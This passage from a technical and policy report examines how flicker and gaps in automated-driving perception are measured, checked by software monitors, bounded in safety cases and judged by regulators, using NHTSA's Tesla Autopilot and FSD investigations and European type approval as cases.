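*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* shows that mAP can miss errors in speed and heading. The system uses neighbouring frames to correct each object's speed and heading. Without this step, mAP stayed at 0.298, but the overall nuScenes score, which also counts these errors, fell by 0.045. Speeds calculated from tracks were worse than speeds calculated from neighbouring frames, because identity switches, in which a track jumps to another object, produced false speeds.

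Changes in confidence are harder to compare. If one detector's score for a lorry falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the first change is twice as large, but the second detector may give lower scores to everything. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* corrects for this before combining changes in confidence with changes in box position, size and heading. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) proposes a similar combined score for lane lines and other map features, based on whether each feature stays present, how much it jitters and how much its shape changes. Combined scores make it easy to rank detectors, but averaging can hide a single dangerous gap in detection.

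A steady output can still be wrong, as the smoothing tests on occupancy networks showed. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026), a study of drone video, adds that a stability score can rise because the software matched fewer observations between frames and so had fewer chances to record a change.

### Requirements that software can check

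Developers can write these measures as requirements in temporal logic, a formal language in which terms such as "always", "until" and "within two seconds" have exact meanings. A program can then check a recording for violations.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the system must assign each newly detected object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short sequence from the KITTI driving recordings, a detector labelled someone a cyclist and two frames later a pedestrian, which the researchers count as a violation. A looser version would require the right class in at least four of every five frames.

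Uber's software in Tempe would have broken the strict rule 4.2 seconds before the crash, when it changed Elaine Herzberg's label from "other" back to "vehicle". That was 1.6 seconds before the last recorded moment when the car could have stopped within its braking limits. A warning would have helped only if the car had been programmed to slow down in response and the rule did not also trigger constantly in harmless traffic.

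Another of their requirements limits how far the probability P of an object's class may fall within two seconds:

P(t′) ≥ 0.9 × P(t), for every t′ from t to t + 2 seconds

The rule makes an exception if the frame rate drops below ten frames a second during the first second. A probability can break the rule even if it ends close to where it started. If a car's probability goes from 0.7 to 0.9 and then to 0.64, the last value is within 10% of the first but 29% below the second. The researchers suggest applying the rule only from the moment the system first detects an object.

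Some requirements can be checked without human labels. For example, an object must not jump across the scene between frames, and every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used their rules to find inconsistent labels in public driving data, but they tested most of the rules on six frames, with object identities assigned by hand. This shows that software can check such rules, but it doesn't measure how often detectors break them. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a tool that checks similar rules while a perception system runs.

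### Model assertions

A model assertion is a short piece of code that flags outputs likely to be wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes three for a detector running on video of a street at night. "Flicker" flags an object that disappears and quickly returns, "appear" flags one that is present only briefly, and "multibox" flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. A fourth, for cars with lidar, flags disagreements between the lidar and camera detectors. Each took no more than 60 lines of code.

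The researchers took 50 random alarms from each assertion and checked by hand whether the detector had really made a mistake.

| Assertion | Real detector errors among 50 alarms |
|---|---|
| Flicker | 48 |
| Appear | 44 |
| Multibox | 50 |
| Lidar and camera disagree | 49 |

The remaining "flicker" and "appear" alarms came from mistakes in deciding which boxes belonged to the same vehicle. Some of the errors the assertions found involved boxes with higher confidence than 94% of the detector's boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

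These figures show that the alarms were usually right, but not how many errors the assertions missed. For example, a detector that never finds a lorry does not trigger the flicker assertion.

Assertions can also supply training data. When the detector lost a car for a moment, the software used nearby frames to fill in the missing box. The researchers retrained the detector on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker assertion and 250 random ones, with no new human labels. Its accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9 mAP, though mAP does not measure how much flicker remained. The flicker assertion could not be used on the nuScenes recordings because their labelled frames are half a second apart.

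In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) replaced hand-written rules with software that learns from existing labels what normal objects look like. The software's alarms were up to twice as likely to be correct as those of earlier assertions. It can check human labels as well as detections, which matters because a missing label can make a real detection look like an error.

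### Warnings while the car is driving

Recent research aims to detect perception failures as they happen. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses summaries of a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames to estimate whether the detector has missed an object. Unlike a flicker check, it does not require the detector to have found the object first.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks temporal-logic rules directly from camera images and attaches a statistical guarantee to the result. One version estimates only the present situation and builds up the history itself. Another estimates whether the parts of each rule have held over time. On a simple pedestrian-crossing test, the first version gave tighter limits for rules about short periods, but the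 second gave limits up to four times tighter for rules about long periods. The guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar scenes because it depends on calibration data that resemble the conditions of use.

An end-to-end driving network may have no reliable list of objects to check. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead apply the rules to the network's internal features. Their results closely matched the true sequence of events in robotic handling tasks, but they did not test the method on cars.

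In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) show how hard it is to make a monitor useful. They trained several monitors to predict from the weather, lighting and image quality whether a camera detector had missed a car ahead. The table gives the percentages of misses caught, calculated from their published rates.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
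|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| The researchers' own, based on fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses but raised so many false alarms that the car could hardly have used its detector. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor caught none of the misses. They still favour it because it rarely interrupts driving, and argue that there was little left for it to improve because they had already excluded the worst conditions. The comparison is rough because the test images contained only about a dozen dangerous misses.

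### From a hazard to a tolerable gap

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For flicker, the argument can start from a hazard, such as hitting a stopped car because the software has stopped detecting it. Engineers then work out how long the software could fail to detect the car without causing a crash, and show that longer gaps in detection are rare enough.

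For a car that keeps a constant speed during the gap:

longest tolerable gap = (d − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v − r

Here d is the distance at which the stopped car comes into view, v is the approaching car's speed, a is its maximum deceleration, and r is the time it needs to confirm the detection and apply the brakes. The table assumes v = 30 metres per second, a = 7 metres per second squared and r = 0.55 seconds.

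| Distance when the stopped car comes into view | Longest tolerable gap | Frames at 36 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 1.31 s | 47 |
| 100 m | 0.64 s | 23 |
| 90 m | 0.31 s | 11 |
| 80 m | None | 0 |

A ten-frame gap in detection is harmless at 120 metres, barely tolerable at 90 and too long at 80. A single limit would therefore be too strict in some situations or too lenient in others.

### A stopped car, worked through

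*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes such an argument for a research car with a lidar detector and a top speed of 40 km/h. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². It starts braking about 35 metres from a stopped car to halt 4 metres short of it.

In the worst case, the software loses the stopped car when it is 19.65 metres away. The research car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second, but it then accelerates at 3.02 metres per second squared because the road ahead appears clear. After 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, which is almost exactly the distance it needs to stop under its hardest braking, so any longer interruption causes a crash.

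At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker loses an object only after nine misses in a row, so the detector must miss the stopped car at least 14 times to cause a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, and the misses are independent, then:

P(at least 14 misses) = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

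C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The researchers measured p on KITTI recordings, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects nearby. They then added a margin for the limited number of test frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with the margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
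| Chance of at least 14 misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Highest likely share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares in the last row gives about 0.01%, or one crash in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car. The detector performed slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost 90% of this risk because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. The easiest way to improve this safety case would be to test more crowded scenes rather than build a better detector.

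The researchers assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. The limit then allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or about 3,100 miles, which would be far too often. But this is an upper limit, because it counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash, although many would be harmless, and because the assumed number of stopped cars is deliberately high.

Assuming that misses are independent, by contrast, can make the risk look too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is unusual enough for the detector to miss it throughout the approach. The chance of a crash then rises from one in 10,000 approaches to about one in 900. A convincing safety case therefore needs measurements of consecutive misses in real driving, including on unusual vehicles.

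Salvi and colleagues reused this argument for a camera detector but treated every missed image as a crash. Their limit is about one crash every 2 kilometres, which is too pessimistic to be useful, mainly because the calculation leaves out how many frames in a row the detector must miss to cause a crash.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets a limit on missed detections across consecutive frames in a simulated emergency-braking system. In at least 99% of five-frame sequences, at ten frames a second, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. On test data, 0.24% of sequences had more misses than that, which is within the 1% allowed. The paper's results section uses an allowance of 3% instead, which the system also meets. The simulated roads were easy, with clear daylight, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

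This requirement would distinguish between the two detectors described at the start of this section. None of the five-frame sequences from the detector with scattered misses would break its limit, but 12.5% of those from the other detector would. The requirement could still allow a rare long gap. A detector that missed a pedestrian for 20 frames in a row, and made no other mistake in 10,000 frames, would break the limit in only 0.22% of sequences. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car would travel 39 metres during that gap. The requirement therefore needs to limit the longest gap as well as the share of bad sequences.

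### What the standards require

Three standards cover this kind of argument, and none of them sets a numerical limit on perception gaps.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but cannot recognise an overturned lorry. It applies to both driver assistance and automated driving. The standard requires developers to identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and test against those criteria. They must also search for dangerous situations they have not anticipated and keep monitoring the system after release. The SMIRK project followed this process.

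ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. A limit on the length of detection gaps, based on braking distance, would fit this approach well, but the developer has to choose its value.

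UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it was not written for systems such as FSD (Supervised). It lists topics that the case must address but lets the developer set the pass criteria. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false.

The standards reasonably set no universal limit, since the tolerable gap depends on speed, distance and braking. But two developers can then follow the same standard with very different limits. None of the standards requires developers to publish how they calculated their limits, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a limit is strict enough.

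### Whether crash rates matter more

Critics of stability measures can fairly object that most flicker is harmless. A parked car on a side street may vanish from the software's output for a second without affecting anything. Hammod (2023), in *Determining Spatial Relevancy of Objects for Improved Development of Multi-Object Tracking*, found that developers could test a perception system on only the objects that might affect the car's path, about 11% of those it observed, without compromising safety. If flicker were spread evenly across objects, about nine in ten cases would involve objects that did not matter. On this view, a car with a flickering display but few crashes is better than one with a steady display that crashes more.

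The objection supports counting only gaps that involve relevant objects and last longer than the tolerable limit. It is a weaker argument for relying on crash rates alone, because those can be measured only after people have been exposed to the risk. Hammod gives the 2016 death rate on American roads as 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new system has a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. The software may change many times over that distance, and one version's record is weaker evidence about the next.

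An overall crash rate can also hide a rare failure. Suppose an update cuts ordinary crashes from 2 per million miles to 1, but makes the car lose sight of overturned lorries and hit one every 10 million miles. The total falls from 2 to 1.1 per million miles, so the update looks like a success, even though the new crashes may be much deadlier. A test that measures the longest gap in detecting unusual vehicles could find this failure before release.

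Stability tests have the opposite weakness, because their link to crashes depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Developers can check some of those assumptions by counting long gaps in detection on the road. The case built by Salay and colleagues allows at most one run of 14 misses every 3,100 miles, or about 320 in a million miles. If a fleet recorded 3,000 in that distance, the argument would have failed, even if drivers had prevented every crash. Software can find many of these gaps in recordings. When a car detects a lorry at 20 metres, a program can check the earlier footage to see how long the lorry had been in view.

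## How regulators judge what driver assistance can perceive

An American carmaker can sell a driver-assistance system without showing a regulator that the system can keep track of a stopped lorry. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no standard covers Level 2 driving as a whole. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which specifies track tests with the rear of another vehicle and with pedestrian dummies. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The car has not detected the child before, so it needs quick detection but no memory to pass. A car passes if it avoids hitting the target, which it could do even if its software lost the target for a few frames.

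NHTSA therefore judges Level 2 systems mainly after they have failed on the road. Federal law requires a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If the manufacturer disagrees, the agency has to prove its case. The law sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so NHTSA considers how often a fault occurs and how much harm it does. It closed the Smart Summon investigation on those grounds. None of the reported incidents had set off an air bag or required a tow, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

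Under this approach, flicker counts as a defect only if NHTSA can connect it to enough harm, using crash reports, drivers' complaints and the company's answers to the agency's questions. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition, supported by three links to video footage, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

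### What the crash-reporting order collects

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and at least one of these things happened:

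- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed

Drivers often take over just before a crash. Without the 30-second rule, a company could avoid reporting a crash in which Autopilot missed a lorry and the driver braked too late.

The 2025 revision also narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that leaves a car needing a tow unless it meets one of the other conditions (*US weakens crash reporting requirements*, 2025, from the European road-safety organisation ETSC). They still have to report tow-aways involving driverless cars, along with many of those cars' minor collisions.

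NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial crash reports a year involving Level 2 systems (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Each report contains a written account and basic facts about the crash, such as its severity, the car's movement beforehand and the road surface. NHTSA's reporting order does not require a record of what the software detected, how confident it was or when it lost a track. A company may describe a detection failure in the written account, but it can ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for.

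An outsider would need these details to connect a crash to perception. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported on three more deadly crashes from NHTSA's filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

The order also leaves out near misses. If a Tesla stops detecting a stationary lorry for two seconds and the driver brakes in time, nobody has to report it. During a public consultation in 2026, NHTSA rejected proposals to collect near misses, total mileage and more detailed data about the crash scene, mainly because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and says it can ask for more information when it investigates.

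The crash reports required by the order are a reasonable basis for choosing which crashes to investigate, but a poor measure of how often perception fails. They include only failures that ended in a serious enough crash, and they don't give the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The order also doesn't provide the count of long detection gaps that a safety case needs.

Even the crash count may be incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla had been filing its crash reports on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla also does not learn about every crash. Its cars mostly send it crash data when an air bag or similar device fires, and air bags deployed in only 18% of the crashes US police recorded in 2021 (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, NHTSA, 2024).

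### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's largest Autopilot investigation began after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. The investigation covered 2,031,220 cars, and investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
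|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

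NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three groups, a total of 467 crashes. The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are the most relevant to perception because in each of them the car failed to stop for something ahead.

The agency used video and vehicle data to work out how long before each crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It had enough data to do this for 109 frontal crashes.

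| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 67 mph, a car travels about 150 metres in that time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes firmly needs about 139 metres to stop, so most of these drivers could probably have avoided the crash. But among 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

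NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, concludes that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot did a lot of the driving in a wide range of places without doing enough to make sure the driver was watching. NHTSA compared it with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

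NHTSA's investigation gives much less detail about why the cars failed to respond. The agency writes that crashes were often severe when the driver was not paying attention and the car encountered something that Autopilot could not detect or respond to. It does not separate the 211 crashes by whether the software never detected the object, lost it, or tracked it but did not respond.

In a fatal crash in July 2023, a 2023 Model Y hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash closely resembled the ones in Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. In its published account, NHTSA does not say whether Autopilot detected the lorry. If it did not, a problem that Tesla had known about for seven years had persisted through several generations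 of sensors and software.

### What recall 23V-838 changed

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered every Tesla with Autopilot, and the remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers could turn off Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting that turns off cruise control at the same time, so that the car slows noticeably |
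| Drivers could use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers could stop paying attention as soon as they turned Autopilot on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers could stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Drivers could miss the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

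All five concern the driver, and none changed how well the car could detect a lorry or keep track of it.

There is a good argument for that choice. The number of crashes caused by missed objects depends on how often the software misses something and how often the driver fails to catch the mistake. If drivers catch 90% of the misses and an update raises that to 95%, crashes from misses fall by half, the same reduction as if the detector missed half as many objects. Better driver attention also helps with failures nobody has anticipated, whereas training a detector on the sides of lorries mostly helps it detect lorries.

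But better detection can address problems that driver attention cannot fully solve. In eight of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, so even a good driver might only have reduced the force of the impact. Drivers also cannot reliably tell when the software has lost track of an object, because the touchscreen does not show everything the car is acting on. And phantom braking happens whether or not the driver is watching.

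### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed EA22002, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering.

Those shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, compared with 45%, 31% and 24% in the original investigation. If the update had worked much better against one kind of crash than another, the mix should have changed, though 20 crashes are too few to detect anything but a large difference. The mix also doesn't indicate whether crashes became rarer overall. To measure that, NHTSA needed the distance cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for weekly figures.

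NHTSA had more direct reasons for doubt. At its test centre, it covered the cabin camera and found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. Owners of existing cars had to turn on the new Autosteer setting themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had released separate updates to reduce skidding and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

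One of the letter's 17 requests did cover perception. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since July 2023 to how Autopilot detects and responds to objects and events. Such a list could show that Tesla had worked on detection, but not whether its cars had become better at keeping track of objects.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had the update, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show how well the update works. The query appears to still be open.

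### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB had recommended stronger measures in 2017, after the Williston crash. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that carmakers had set such limits.

The other five carmakers replied, but by early 2020 Tesla had not, and the NTSB's chairman publicly criticised the company. Tesla told the Delray Beach investigators that limits of this kind did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. That position is consistent with the legal definition of driver assistance, but it relies on drivers knowing what the software cannot detect. The Delray Beach driver had no obvious way to tell that the car's emergency braking was not designed to handle crossing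 lorries.

The 2023 recall partly addressed the recommendation on monitoring drivers, but did much less to limit where they could use Autopilot. NHTSA had identified use away from highways as a problem. Tesla responded by checking the driver's attention more strictly near traffic controls, but still let Autopilot work there.

Limiting where a driver assistance system works can make up for poor perception without improving it. If the software often fails to detect crossing lorries, blocking Autopilot on roads with junctions removes most of the situations where that failure could kill someone. But drivers also lose the system on many roads where it usually works, and some of them may drive worse without it.

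In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA test collision-avoidance systems against a wider range of obstacles, including crossing vehicles and roadside safety equipment such as crash cushions. The 2024 emergency-braking rule added pedestrians, but its vehicle tests still use the rear of a car, not the side of a lorry. Even the tests the NTSB wanted would mainly show whether a car responds to an obstacle, not how steadily it detects one.

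### Red lights and railway crossings

NHTSA came closer to asking whether detection is stable over time in its investigation of traffic violations by FSD. It opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some reports concern wrong lanes and wrong-way driving, but others concern whether FSD correctly detects traffic lights.

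In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that a Tesla did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or failed to detect and display the light's state correctly. In six further cases, a car entered a junction against a red light and crashed. At least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable cause. Tesla has since taken action there.

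Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) says investigators inferred from the stops that the fault might lie in the car's decisions and not in its perception. That conclusion does not appear in NHTSA's documents, and the evidence does not require it. A car may correctly detect a red light and stop, then set off again because its software loses the light, changes the label to green or starts following another lane's signal. A planning error could produce the same behaviour.

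In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. For each incident involving a crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how FSD perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, including every later change. It must also show whether the perception was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what information it gave the driver.

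Such a timeline could reveal flicker, for example if FSD reported red, then nothing, then green while the real light stayed red. The map data could help too, because a map can show that a junction has traffic lights even when the cameras stop detecting them. That gives the car a reason to be cautious, but the map can't show what colour the lights are.

The letter extended the investigation's list of alleged violations to signals, signs and markings at railway crossings. Crossings are hard to detect for a system with a short memory, because their warning lights flash alternately and their barrier arms are thin. A network that processed each frame separately would have to recognise the crossing even in frames where a lamp was dark. NHTSA has not said whether this difficulty caused any of the incidents.

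Tesla received an extension until 23 February 2026 for most of its answers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) states that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to check by hand, at about 300 a day. For the detailed incident data, including the timelines, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week and to request a further extension. Sina reported in September 2026 that the case was still a preliminary evaluation with no recall.

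The American system can therefore produce detailed evidence about how a car perceived the road over time, but only for selected crashes and long after they happened, and the evidence is often kept confidential. EA26002, the investigation into glare, fog and dust, works the same way. Neither case sets a standard that new cars must meet before sale.

### Approval before sale

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a car. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the requirements for Level 2 systems in the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries, but not in the United States.

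The regulation requires the manufacturer to describe what the system can detect and the limits within which it works. Within those limits, the system must respond to its surroundings. It must also try to recognise when it has reached them, tell the driver and hand back control in a way the driver can manage. The car must show whether the system is active and what it is about to do, and warn drivers who stop watching the road. An approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system and report safety problems to the authority.

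These rules go further than the American ones because someone outside the company examines the system's perception before customers use it. But the regulation doesn't limit how long the system may lose an object or how often the object's label may change. The driving tests would reveal a loss of detection only if it lasted long enough to affect how the car drove.

Tests before sale would also miss rare failures. Suppose a system loses track of a stopped lorry for a dangerously long time on one approach in 1,000. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 test runs is about 2%, and an authority would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A large fleet might make a million such approaches in a year and lose track of the lorry in 1,000 of them. If drivers caught 95% of those failures, about 50 crashes would remain for a regulator to investigate. Reports from the road are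 therefore better than tests at finding rare faults, although tests are better at catching common ones before anyone gets hurt. The reporting duties in Regulation 171 are meant to cover both kinds of fault.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, led the European assessment of FSD (Supervised). Regulation 171 did not cover everything the system did, so Tesla combined approval under that regulation with an exemption for new technology. EU law allows such an exemption if the manufacturer shows that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. An authority can grant it for its own country, and other countries can then choose to accept it. RDW approved the system in 2026 after testing it on a track and on public roads.

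The approval is good evidence that FSD (Supervised) drove acceptably in RDW's tests with a driver supervising. It is weaker evidence that the system keeps track of objects it temporarily can't detect. Detailed test reports for approvals are not normally public, so outsiders cannot tell whether RDW tested the car with a pedestrian hidden behind a van, measured gaps in detection, or judged only how the car drove.

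China is also moving towards compulsory testing. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft national standard for Level 2 systems and proposed applying it to new models from January 2027. The draft combines track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents, and it requires driver monitoring and data recording. Like Regulation 171, it mainly tests how the car responds in set situations, and a car could pass without its maker measuring how steadily it tracks objects.

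Tesla still did not have full approval for FSD in China in September 2026, according to Sina. Several hundred employees were testing version 14.2 there, while customers who had paid 64,000 yuan (about $9,000) for the package could use only basic driver assistance.
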